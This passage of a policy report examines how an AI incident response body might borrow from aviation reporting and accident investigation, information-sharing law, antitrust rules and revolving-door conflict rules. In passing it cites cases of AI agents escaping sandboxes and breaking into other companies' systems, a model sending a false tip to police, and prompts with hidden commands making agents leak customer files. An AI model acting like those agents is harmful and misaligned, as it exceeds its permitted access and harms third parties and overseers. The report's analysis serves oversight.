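The FAA therefore asked NASA to receive and analyse the reports. NASA was already studying human error in aviation and had no power to punish pilots. The two agencies signed an agreement in August 1975, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) replaced the FAA's scheme in April 1976. The FAA paid part of the cost.

Reports increased about tenfold. Aviation groups attributed much of the increase to the promise of immunity, but the FAA's own 1975 scheme had also offered a limited waiver of penalties, so the change of host probably mattered too. The main aviation organisations also began recommending the system to their members, which makes the causes hard to separate.

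### How NASA handles a report

1. The reporter fills in a form with a detachable strip for name and contact details.
2. NASA checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. It sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with the names still attached.
3. If a report describes an urgent hazard, NASA removes the names and alerts the FAA and others who need to know.
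4. An analyst may call the reporter for more detail. In 1979 about 16% of reports needed a call, and analysts reached roughly 70% of those people.
5. NASA stamps the strip with the date, returns it and keeps no copy. It also deletes anything in the report that could identify the people involved.
6. The anonymous version goes into a database that analysts search for patterns.

ASRS protects a pilot in two ways. NASA doesn't tell the FAA who reported, and the FAA may not use the report to punish anyone, except in cases of crimes or accidents. But the FAA may learn of the same mistake from radar or another pilot, and then it can still investigate. Even if it finds that the pilot broke a rule, it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions in FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) are met:

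- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the pilot guilty of another violation in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that he or she sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when he or she knew or should have known about it.

The returned strip serves as the pilot's proof. The FAA says NASA has never breached the system's confidentiality.

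Under the original, broader waiver, if one person reported an incident, the FAA dropped disciplinary action against everyone involved. In 1979, FAA administrator Langhorne Bond tried to abolish the waiver. He said it had blocked 116 cases against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, while the FAA completed 324. He also complained that one airline gave its pilots blank forms to file whenever they might have broken a rule.

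Defenders replied that only about 3% of reports concerned cases the FAA was pursuing. Both figures could be right, since a small share of reports could block a large share of cases. John Burton, the congressman who oversaw the programme, pointed out that about 28% of the halted cases had failed because the FAA did not or could not check with NASA within the 45-day limit.

The compromise limited the waiver to the person who files the report, added the clean-record condition and let the FAA finish its investigations. The FAA also wrote its promise not to use the reports into its regulations, so a later administrator could not drop the promise simply by announcing it.

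### What two million reports can show

NASA expected about 2,000 reports a year but at first received more than 5,000. Wei and Heim put the total at over two million, an average of more than 40,000 a year. The narrower waiver evidently didn't stop people from reporting. But organisations can now forward reports from their own internal systems, so the early and later figures aren't fully comparable.

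One early report came from a pilot approaching Las Vegas on a moonless night. Controllers had cleared him to descend to 3,500 feet and then directed him over ground where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. It was the second such report, so NASA told the FAA, which changed its procedures even though neither pilot had crashed and there was no accident to investigate.

The reports can't show how often something goes wrong, because people choose whether to file them. AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from an association of private pilots and aircraft owners, says pilots often file to obtain the waiver. Mistakes that might bring a penalty are therefore probably overrepresented. Bond also complained that the reports were unverified and told the FAA little it did not already know. An AI incident response body would have the same difficulty estimating how often things go wrong. If one developer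 reported twice as many near misses as another, that could be because its agents were more dangerous or because its staff were more honest.

The system has not transferred easily to other industries. NASA runs a similar one for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 companies had joined by 2022, and some of those quit because they thought it was ineffective. A host that can't punish still has to offer companies something useful, such as warnings about flaws others have found.

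### The NTSB

Congress created the NTSB in 1967 within the Transportation Department, which also contains the FAA. In 1974 it made the NTSB fully independent of the department, whose own rules or oversight might have contributed to an accident. The president appoints the NTSB's five board members for five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party (Elias, 2006, *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board*). Even with these rules in place, President Trump dismissed a member, Alvin Brown, in May 2025.

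The NTSB can demand evidence, but it can't write safety rules or fine an airline. It makes recommendations, which regulators and companies may reject. By 2006 it had issued more than 12,000, and about 83% had led to acceptable improvements, though some took many years. After TWA flight 800 exploded in 1996, the NTSB called for measures to make fuel tanks less flammable. A decade later, the FAA had still only proposed a rule.

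US law bars people who sue for damages from using the board's accident reports as evidence. This mainly protects the board's conclusions about the cause, because lawyers can still use the investigators' factual reports. Victims therefore keep access to the facts, and the board can state a cause without deciding a lawsuit.

### Letting manufacturers help to investigate

The NTSB has about 400 employees and investigates about 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year, plus about 500 in other forms of transport. NTSB's *The Party System* explains that the agency copes partly by inviting airlines, manufacturers and other organisations with relevant expertise to join an investigation as "parties". The NTSB chooses the parties, except for the FAA, which takes part automatically.

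Parties to an NTSB investigation help establish the facts, which NTSB staff then analyse on their own. Parties may submit their own analysis. The NTSB forbids them to withhold relevant information and can expel them for misconduct. In April 2018 it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash involving the company's Autopilot system, because Tesla had published details the NTSB had not yet checked. Tesla said it had already decided to withdraw.

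The objection, as Salon (1999) put it, was that the people with the most to lose from a finding were helping to determine the cause. Jim Hall, then the NTSB's chairman, asked the research organisation RAND to examine how the agency worked. *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000), the resulting report, concluded that the party system worked well in most circumstances but that conflicts of interest could damage an investigation's integrity, or appear to. It recommended giving experts from universities and government laboratories a larger part in investigations.

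Hall defended the system in *Remarks of Jim Hall, Chairman* because he doubted that such a small agency could finish its investigations promptly without the parties' skills, unless it got far more resources. The NTSB did sign an agreement with NASA and work closely with several military laboratories, but by 2006 outside experts still had a smaller role than the companies.

The investigation of American Airlines flight 587, which crashed in New York in November 2001, shows why RAND was worried. Ellen Engleman Conners, who chaired the NTSB when the inquiry ended, said the airline and Airbus, which made the aircraft, had both put intense pressure on board members. A divided board changed the order in which NTSB staff had proposed listing the causes, putting more emphasis on the design of the rudder controls and less on the airline's pilot training. Two members objected in writing. Elias notes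 that the new order matched the board's latest recommendations, so there was a plausible reason for the change. Conners said lobbying had delayed investigations but had not changed their outcome.

An AI developer would have a similar interest in whether a report listed a faulty sandbox or the model's behaviour first. If an AI version of the NTSB had examined the Hugging Face breach, it could have made both OpenAI and Hugging Face parties to the investigation. OpenAI's engineers would have explained the agents' logs, while Hugging Face would have had reason to challenge any finding that mainly blamed its security.

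### A warning in October and an offer in November

The Super Intelligence Force began with a threat. Its October statement about Anthropic's visa applications called reporting and fixing such incidents a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), which relays an Axios story, reports that the statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement. The force's leaders also said they would not tolerate "inadequate corrective action" or "a failure to take responsibility", as Stan reported. A week later, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary incident practices.

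On 12 November, task force officials recommended that agencies limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, to encourage AI companies to report critical incidents. They said older standards for acting on cyber incidents might be outdated and could discourage companies from sharing information. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) attributes this account to an official who was not named because the meeting was private.

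The task force's advice moves towards the aviation model, but a developer's lawyer would have trouble relying on it. The FAA has published its conditions and put its promise not to use the reports in its regulations, whereas the task force has only advised other agencies. The 12 months would end in November 2027, nine months after the task force's term ends. The advice also doesn't bind California's attorney general or the EU's AI Office.

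The force combines the two roles that aviation separates. Emil Michael is designing its reporting system, while Andrew Ferguson of the FTC leads its law enforcement work. The FTC had already raised the possibility of legal action over AI companies' unsafe products. A developer that reports to Michael's system will want to know whether Ferguson's staff can read the report, the same doubt pilots had about the FAA in 1975.

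GovAI proposes piloting safe harbours, which would shield companies that report early and candidly from specified penalties. It would combine them with compulsory independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, and checks that developers have fixed the failures. This would handle misconduct better than general leniency, because a company could not avoid an investigation by reporting first. But the pilot would have to specify whether the protection covered only the company's report or also what investigators found afterwards. If it covered both, a company could report a small failure to avoid penalties for a larger one.

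IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also recommends safe harbours and describes a way to pressure companies even without a regulator. Developers would pay a deposit before joining a voluntary reporting scheme and get it back in stages if they took part in good faith. For a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, the deposit would have to be very large to matter.

### A waiver for a pilot and a waiver for a company

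ASRS mostly protects individuals, but an AI incident report would usually come from one of a few large companies. The FAA's four conditions would work differently for them:

| Condition | For a pilot | For an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| The violation was inadvertent | Investigators have to judge one person's actions | Nobody told the agent to break in, but a manager may have ignored a warning that it could |
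| No crime or accident | Most mistakes are neither | A break-in can look like a computer crime, so the report might go to prosecutors with the company's name on it |
| No violation found in five years | Many pilots can meet this | A company that runs thousands of tests could lose the waiver after its first incident |
| Report within ten days | Pilots often notice a mistake at once | Anthropic took about two months to detect its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police |

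The ten-day limit would still be useful. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach, so it would have lost the waiver. Anthropic might have kept the waiver after the Philadelphia tip if it reported soon after detection, unless a regulator decided that it should have noticed sooner.

The exception for crimes would need rewriting, because it would exclude from the waiver the break-ins that an AI body most needs to hear about. The body could send prosecutors only reports that suggest a person acted deliberately, for instance by ordering an agent to break in or by destroying its logs.

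The FAA's Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program is a closer model for companies. An airline can avoid a fine if it reports an inadvertent violation before the FAA learns of it, stops the violation at once and agrees to a lasting fix, which the FAA then checks. The regulator itself receives these reports, and it risks becoming too friendly with the airlines.

In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed compulsory crack inspections on 46 aircraft. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure even though the airline kept flying some of them uninspected. Two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress. In 2008 the FAA proposed a fine of $10.2 million, and Southwest later settled for $7.5 million. An AI regulator overseeing only a handful of companies could become similarly close to them. Wei and Heim also raise the concern that an AI regulator could be captured if it copied the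 FAA's collaborative approach.

They also doubt that AI developers would join a voluntary system as readily as pilots did. Developers compete intensely and have been reluctant to share data about their models. Labour unions help to run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes, but AI companies have almost no unions. Removing names would also protect a developer much less than a pilot, because it would be easier to guess who filed a report in a group as small as the Frontier Model Forum, which has six members.

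An AI body could still protect individual engineers. Unlike pilots, they have no licence to lose, so a waiver of government penalties would be worth little to them. They are more likely to fear their employer. The body could accept reports from them directly, remove details that reveal who wrote them, and contact the company only after finding a way to raise the problem without exposing the reporter, such as asking every developer to check for the same flaw.

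### Separate units for reports and investigations

An AI incident response body could combine the two aviation models by running each in a separate unit. A confidential desk would take reports of mistakes and near misses from companies and their employees. An investigation unit would examine serious incidents, whoever reported them, and have the legal power to demand logs. A regulator outside the body would decide whether to punish anyone.

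Near misses would probably make up most of the desk's work. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. If the investigation unit took ten serious cases a year, and each case occupied five people for six months, the unit would need 25 investigators. At $250,000 each, they would cost $6.25 million a year. With the $3.75 million incident desk costed earlier, the total would be $10 million, about what CAISSI was due to receive in 2026.

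The desk would need to be kept separate from enforcement staff, as the E-ISAC is from NERC's, but that separation should never delay a warning. If an agent has entered a hospital's network, the desk has to tell the hospital, even if the hospital then complains to the regulator.

Repeated near misses are harder to handle. If a developer reports the same unrepaired flaw three times and nobody has been hurt, no victim will alert the investigators. NASA couldn't easily spot a repeat offender, because it deletes the names from reports. An AI desk could keep companies' names in a sealed file and refer a company to the investigation unit if the company had not fixed a reported flaw by an agreed date. This deadline would give developers a reason to fix the flaw, whereas referring them after a third report would tempt them to stop reporting after the second.

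## Legal protection for firms that share information

Even if regulators promised not to punish a developer for what it reports, private parties could sue. A user whose chat appears in a shared log could claim a privacy violation, and customers could allege that rivals colluded by exchanging information. Developers say these risks deter them from telling competitors about flaws their systems may have in common. Critics reply that broad immunity would help companies hide failures and privately agree to compete less.

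In a letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups told Senate leaders in September 2026 that AI companies "have not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents". The groups asked for binding standards and did not discuss immunity, but their complaint explains why critics distrust any law that would make incidents easier to keep private.

The main US law protecting firms that share information is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it.

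### What competition law forbids

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, as illegal whatever their effects. They judge most others, including exchanges of information, under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Lawyers are cautious about such exchanges because a private plaintiff who wins can recover three times its losses.

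Exchanging technical threat data usually passes this test, because a rival can't work out a company's future prices from a sandbox vulnerability. Companies complained that antitrust law discouraged them from discussing cyber threats, according to *FTC and DOJ Release Guidance on Antitrust Implications of Cybersecurity Information Sharing* (2014). In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC responded with a joint statement that properly designed sharing was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The agencies called cybersecurity sharing "very different" from sharing prices, output or business plans, as Cooley's *FTC and DOJ* reports. Companies still need safeguards to keep that information out of the exchange, according to Cadwalader's *DOJ and FTC Release Joint Antitrust Policy Statement* (2014).

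The 2014 statement doesn't bind courts or private plaintiffs, and the FTC and the Justice Department wrote it to address hacking. In December 2024 they withdrew their more general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000, and told companies to consult the statutes and case law. In February 2026 they asked for comments on a replacement, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026). They do not appear to have withdrawn the 2014 statement.

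### Agreeing to delay a release

Suppose a developer warns two rivals that its agents escaped through a security flaw in widely used software. One rival postpones its next model to check for the flaw, and the other releases on schedule. Each rival decided alone, so the antitrust risk is small. If all three companies instead agree not to release a model before March, they have limited what customers can buy, and a court may view the agreement as closer to a cartel.

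A safety motive may not protect developers from antitrust liability if they agree to delay a product. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to design unsafe structures, but the Court refused to weigh public safety against competition. Developers could argue instead that a delay improves competition by giving customers a more reliable product, but they would have to prove it.

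This problem reached the courts in September 2026, when a lawsuit accused four developers of illegally coordinating to slow AI development (ABC15, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). AI companies had also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse".

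In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question about slowdowns opposed a formal exemption but thought agency guidance would help. One pointed out that industries have often used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another preferred guidance because agencies can amend it more easily than Congress can amend a statute. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies how it would treat a specific plan. These letters could work for a standing exchange of incident reports, but probably not for an emergency, unless the department answered much faster than usual.

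An incident response body could avoid most of the antitrust risk by sending every developer the same technical warning and letting each decide what to do. Its staff should not relay promises between developers, such as "we'll wait if they do", because courts can treat a go-between as part of a conspiracy. If all developers have to wait, a government agency with legal authority should order them to.

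### The 2015 sharing act, clause by clause

The act allows companies to share certain information about cyber threats with one another and with the federal government, as Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains. Sharing is voluntary. The main provisions are:

- Cyber threat indicator: information needed to describe or identify a threat, such as a security flaw, a way of defeating a security control, or the harm an incident caused. A threat is an action on or through a computer system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its data. Merely breaking a consumer product's terms of service doesn't count.
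- Defensive measure: a technique or tool that detects, prevents or reduces a threat or flaw, such as a filter. Tools that break into or seriously damage other people's systems without their consent don't count.
- Personal data: before sharing, a company must remove anything that it knows to be personal information and that does not directly relate to the threat.
- Liability: courts must dismiss lawsuits against a company for sharing or receiving indicators and defensive measures as the act allows.
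- Antitrust: exchanging this information for cybersecurity purposes does not violate antitrust law. The act does not permit companies to exchange prices, customer lists or plans for future competition.
- Public records: nobody can obtain the shared information through federal or state freedom-of-information laws.
- Regulatory use: governments may not use it to regulate a company's lawful activities, though it can inform general cybersecurity rules.

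The liability clause protects companies only for sharing information, so Hugging Face, for instance, could still sue OpenAI over the break-in. The act also allows prosecutors to use shared information in computer crime cases, so a developer that reported its own agent's break-in could still face a criminal investigation. These limits partly answer the critics, since a company can't escape responsibility for a failure by reporting it.

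According to the Congressional Research Service, recent inspectors' reviews have not found that anyone shared personal information in violation of the act. But cyber threat indicators are often short technical items such as web addresses. An AI agent's transcript might contain a patient's medical records or a user's private conversation, and removing those would take much more work.

### Expiry, renewals and the effect of the lapse

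The act expired on 30 September 2025, at the start of a government shutdown. Congress revived it on 12 November until the end of January, according to McDonald Hopkins' *The uncertain future of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*. On 3 February 2026 President Trump signed another extension, to 30 September. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) explains that this extension applied retroactively to the original expiry date. Companies that had shared information while the act had lapsed therefore regained their protection, but they could not have counted on this when they shared it. A stopgap funding bill then moved the expiry date to 11 December, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

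On 5 December, the act had six days left before it expired. The House version of the annual defence bill would renew it for ten years, but the Senate version would not (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026). Thirty-five business groups have asked Congress to adopt the House's extension. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, will not support a long renewal without a provision to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

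Nobody appears to have measured how the lapse affected sharing. Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?* warned that the legal risk had grown, particularly for exchanges between private companies. Michael Daniel runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence. He told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" without a long-term extension, but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share.

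Daniel's impression suggests that established groups can keep sharing information for a while without secure legal protection. It is weaker evidence of how a developer would act when first deciding whether to tell rivals about an embarrassing escape. Even good figures would be hard to interpret, because CISA was also sending fewer alerts, which Daniel attributes to staff and budget cuts.

### Four AI incidents under the act

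The act doesn't mention AI, so lawyers have to fit AI incidents into definitions written for hacking. Courts apparently haven't had to do this yet.

| Incident | Does it fit? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model from a developer's servers | Yes | It is an ordinary attack on a computer system |
| A group sends thousands of malicious prompts | Partly | It depends on whether the prompts threaten a system or its data |
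| An agent breaks into another company without being told to | Mostly | The definition of a threat doesn't require a human attacker |
| Testers find that a model has a dangerous capability | Mostly not | A capability is not an action against a computer system |

The developer of the stolen model could share the attacker's methods, the flaw the attacker used and a description of what was taken. Distillation, which is copying a model by training another on its answers, is harder to classify because a copier using an ordinary account may have broken only the terms of service. Daniel thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what is needed for AI, but that Congress should add distillation attacks.

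The prompt campaign fits if the prompts contain hidden commands that make an agent leak a customer's files, since the commands are a way of defeating a security control. If the prompts instead get a chatbot to explain how to make a biological weapon, the answer may be dangerous but no computer system is under attack, so a developer that shared them with a rival would have a much weaker claim to protection.

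The act covers an agent's break-in because coverage depends on the action and its possible effect on a system. The developer could share the addresses the agent used, the security hole it found and the damage it did. It is less clear whether the act covers an explanation of how training shaped the agent's behaviour, or an engineer's earlier warning that managers ignored. An incident response body would need both to prevent a repeat. Some control incidents fall outside the act altogether. For example, the false tip that Anthropic's model sent to the Philadelphia police wasted officers' time but apparently did not threaten a computer system.

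In the last example, whether a finding counts as an indicator depends on what the testers found. If the model discovered flaws in a browser, each flaw is an indicator. The general finding that the model is good at discovering flaws probably isn't one, and neither is a finding that it could help someone make a pathogen.

### How protection depends on the host

A developer that sends an indicator to any federal agency gets the public-records exemption and the limit on regulatory use. But protection from lawsuits generally covers electronic reports only if the developer uses the channel that CISA runs for the Department of Homeland Security, so a first report emailed directly to CAISSI or the NSA would normally not be covered. The president can open a second protected channel at another department, but Congress excluded the Defense Department and the NSA. Emil Michael's reporting system would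 have to send reports through CISA or another civilian department for developers to have this protection under current law.

A report sent through CISA could still reach the Pentagon. The U.S. Code names seven "appropriate Federal entities", including the Defense and Justice Departments, and the act requires the Department of Homeland Security to pass indicators on to the others. If Anthropic reported a flaw in Claude this way, the information could reach the Defense Department, which the company is fighting in court.

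An ISAC is a private organisation, so developers that exchange indicators through it are protected from lawsuits and antitrust claims. Freedom-of-information laws generally don't apply to its files. However, the act preserves legal privilege only for information that a company gives to the federal government. If a company sent its lawyers' analysis of an incident to an ISAC, a plaintiff could argue that the analysis was no longer confidential.

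A private university such as Carnegie Mellon is in much the same position as an ISAC. A public university is usually part of a state government, but under the act, state public-records laws don't apply to the indicators it receives. Either kind of university can still receive a subpoena, as the SEI did over its Tor research.

A foreign government institute offers the least protection, because the act's definitions exclude foreign governments. An American developer that sent an indicator to UK AISI could not rely on the act if somebody sued over the disclosure. Britain's Freedom of Information Act also applies to the institute's parent department, although it has exemptions for confidential and commercially sensitive material. In a federation of national contact points, the developer could report to CISA, and American officials could alert their British counterparts, but the Americans could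 then delay the warning.

### Proposals to cover AI incidents

In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would create an antitrust exemption for AI companies that share information about defined security risks. The companies could also coordinate "limited delays or restrictions", according to PolicyRisk's document of the same name. They would have to notify the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division in writing, and courts could stop conduct that harmed competition or made the security risks worse.

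In *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane (2026) support the bill because they think legal uncertainty can deter legitimate cooperation. The notice requirement is a safeguard, since secret agreements would not qualify. But the bill would also protect what companies submit from public disclosure, so outsiders might struggle to tell whether a delay was necessary or just convenient. The bill may also miss many control incidents, such as a developer's own agent breaking into a hospital. In a statement from the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), both sponsors stressed a different problem, the need to stop China from stealing American technology.

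A House amendment drafted in June (House Rules Committee 2026) would offer a similar exemption as an affirmative defence, so a company would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and only for the permitted purpose. This would discourage abuse, but the company might face an expensive lawsuit before it knew whether it was protected. The amendment would not permit price-fixing or exchanges of price and cost information, but unlike the 2015 sharing act, it doesn't explicitly rule out exchanges of customer lists or future competitive plans. Those plans could include release dates, which critics fear developers will discuss.

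Senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026). Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would instead create a voluntary reporting system for AI safety incidents (Tech Policy Press, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

ARI wants the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure and put CISA in charge of the sector's cyber risks (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). Developers could then get free threat intelligence and help with incidents. The designation would not change the 2015 sharing act's definitions, but it could strengthen developers' claim to protection under a 2002 law on critical infrastructure information, which does not expire. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security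 official, told Johnson that choosing a lead agency for AI security would start a bureaucratic turf war.

Congress could instead extend the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to cover control incidents and near misses, while keeping its ban on exchanging competitive plans. The new protection could apply only to developers that also send their reports to the incident response body and warn any victims. Developers could then compare technical evidence without fear of an antitrust suit, but they couldn't use the exemption to keep an incident among themselves.

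## Staff who move between developers and the body

An incident response body needs people who can read an agent's transcript, rebuild the sandbox it escaped from and notice when a developer's explanation doesn't fit the evidence. Most people with these skills work for developers or used to. Supporters of hiring them argue that the body would otherwise have to accept whatever the developer's engineers told it. Critics reply that someone who came from a developer, or hopes to join one, may treat that developer leniently.

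### Four kinds of tie

An engineer on secondment from a developer works for the body while the developer keeps paying her. After a year or so she goes back, and she may take knowledge of rivals' failures with her. Because her managers there will decide her next promotion, she would find it harder than any other member of staff to sign a report that embarrassed the developer.

A permanent recruit from a developer no longer has a boss there to please, but he still has friends there and might have to judge a sandbox he helped to design. He may also share his former colleagues' assumptions. Geoffrey Irving, who left Google DeepMind for UK AISI, writes in *Reflections on AISI* that he had underrated research outside developers because he had his "AI lab blinders on". He was discussing research, but an investigator with the same habit could accept a weak safeguard because every developer uses it.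 A recruit who left his old company angry might instead be too harsh on it.

The hope of a job at a developer can affect an analyst's work long before she leaves the body, even if no developer has promised her anything. If she does join one, her new employer may also benefit from what she knows about its competitors.

Staff who still hold shares or options in a developer have a financial interest in the body's findings, whatever their friendships or career plans. An investigator who owns Anthropic shares could gain from a lenient report on Anthropic, and perhaps from a severe one on OpenAI.

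Anthropic's public offering on 19 November 2026 increased the amount that a former employee working at the body could lose from a damaging incident report. The Associated Press reported that the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, and Fortune put the shares about 45% above their $83 offer price on 4 December. At that price, 20,000 shares were worth about $2.4 million, and a report that cut the price by 5% would lose their owner about $120,000. That is more than half the top salary of £145,000 (about $193,000) in the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest- Red Team*, a 2026 advertisement for people who test models for weaknesses.

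The offering also made the body's unpublished findings valuable to anyone who trades the shares. Companies that go public usually stop employees from selling their shares for about six months, so a new recruit might not be able to sell immediately. After that, the listing makes selling much easier. The listing may also help recruitment, because some employees will be rich enough to accept a public-sector salary.

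### Moves at UK AISI

Several leaders of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) came from developers. The institute says Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, is a former head of OpenAI's governance team. Irving, its chief scientist, announced in 2026 that he was leaving to start a nonprofit but would keep advising the institute. Staff have also gone to developers. Tomek Korbak gave UK AISI as his employer on a July 2025 research paper and later joined OpenAI.

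Nobody has published a full count of these moves. DSIT, then UK AISI's parent department, recorded two officials who joined Anthropic in 2025, but did not list either as UK AISI staff. Daisy McGregor, a deputy director for international AI policy, started 18 days after leaving. DSIT told her not to engage with the government for three months and restricted her lobbying for a year, but let her work on the government's agreement with Anthropic. James Lowe, head of AI engineering, left on 1 December and started at Anthropic the next day. DSIT (2026) recorded no moves to an AI developer in the first three months of 2026.

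The Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* cover senior officials for two years after they leave and most others for one. Officials below the highest grades must apply for approval only in certain circumstances, such as when they dealt with the new employer in their last two years or saw its competitors' sensitive information. Many UK AISI testers would probably have to apply on both grounds. The department can impose a waiting period of up to two years and may pay the official during that time. But departments publish these decisions only for senior staff, so outsiders wouldn't normally learn that a research engineer had moved to OpenAI.

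Enforcement has been weak. *Revolving-doors shakeup* (Markson, 2025) reports that Eric Pickles, a former chair of the committee that advised on the most senior moves, called it "next to useless". The government abolished the committee that autumn. In April 2026, its successor for officials, the Civil Service Commission, began its first audit of how departments handle moves by staff in lower grades (Markson, 2026, *Civil Service Commission launches review of revolving-doors rules*).

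UK AISI's clearest published conflict terms, set out in DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, are for the technology investor who became its first chair in June 2023. Hogarth sold his shares in Anthropic and two other AI companies within the institute's remit. The sales came after June 2023 but used that month's value, so he could not profit from anything that happened while he was chair. He also arranged to make no personal gain from a fourth company, Stability AI. He agreed to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had an interest, and not to share non-public information with his outside businesses.

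Politicians also have ties to developers. Rishi Sunak, who launched UK AISI as prime minister, later became a senior adviser to Anthropic. The official *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* records that he met the company at one roundtable while in office, and finds no suggestion that he made decisions in expectation of the job.

### Moves at CAISSI, and the dismissal of its director

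In April 2024 the Commerce Department made Paul Christiano head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Axios (2024) reported that he had previously run a team at OpenAI. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, joined Anthropic within months of leaving.

CAISSI does not appear to publish conflict rules of its own, so its employees follow general federal law:

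- Shares: employees may not work on a case that would affect their own investments. There is an exception for holdings of up to $15,000 in listed companies, which Anthropic's shares could not meet before the offering.
- Former employers: for a year after leaving a company, employees may need permission to work on a case that involves it.
- Outside pay: a company generally may not pay or top up a federal employee's salary, although Congress has allowed some exchange programmes.
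- Later jobs: former employees may never represent a company before the government on a specific case they handled personally. Senior officials also may not lobby their old agency for a year.

These rules would not normally stop an analyst from leaving the body and immediately joining a developer she had investigated, provided she stepped aside from the case when she began discussing the job.

The rules also played no visible part in the dismissal of Collin Burns as CAISI's director in April 2026. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), which summarizes a Washington Post report, says he started on a Monday and the White House forced him out on Thursday. The Post's unnamed sources said officials were worried about his time at Anthropic, and one added that some senior White House figures had not known about the appointment in advance.

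The Commerce Department's account gives no reason for replacing Burns. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct Federal* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department chose Chris Fall while Burns was still completing onboarding. An official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. The Associated Press story that ABC News carried in November says the director was "hired and then fired within days" and also gives no reason.

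Burns's connection with Anthropic probably contributed to his dismissal, but the evidence comes mainly from anonymous sources. The evidence that officials feared he would be lenient towards the company is weaker. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock to take the job. The government was also still using Anthropic's technology. Mitchell cites an Axios report that the NSA had the company's Mythos model. Officials may instead have objected to hiring someone from a company they were fighting. Other researchers could reasonably conclude that giving up their shares would not protect them from the same treatment.

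### Three studies of the revolving door

Economists have measured how regulators behave when they may later work for industry, and their results conflict.

In a 2015 study, Ed deHaan and colleagues followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 accounting cases between 1990 and 2007. They measured toughness by the share of investors' losses the SEC recovered, whether criminal proceedings followed and whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend SEC targets had generally been tougher, perhaps to show their skill, though the researchers found some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

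Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found the opposite at the US patent office. They analysed more than a million decisions by patent examiners. Examiners who later joined law firms that file applications granted roughly 13–18% more patents to their future employers. They were also more generous to other likely employers, especially when those firms were hiring. Later inventors cited the resulting patents less often, which suggests the extra patents were weaker.

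David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) used online CVs to trace the careers of about 35,000 US bank regulators. Moves in both directions increased when enforcement was intense. If banks mainly rewarded leniency with jobs, departures should have fallen at those times. The researchers thought it more likely that banks were hiring people who understood complicated rules.

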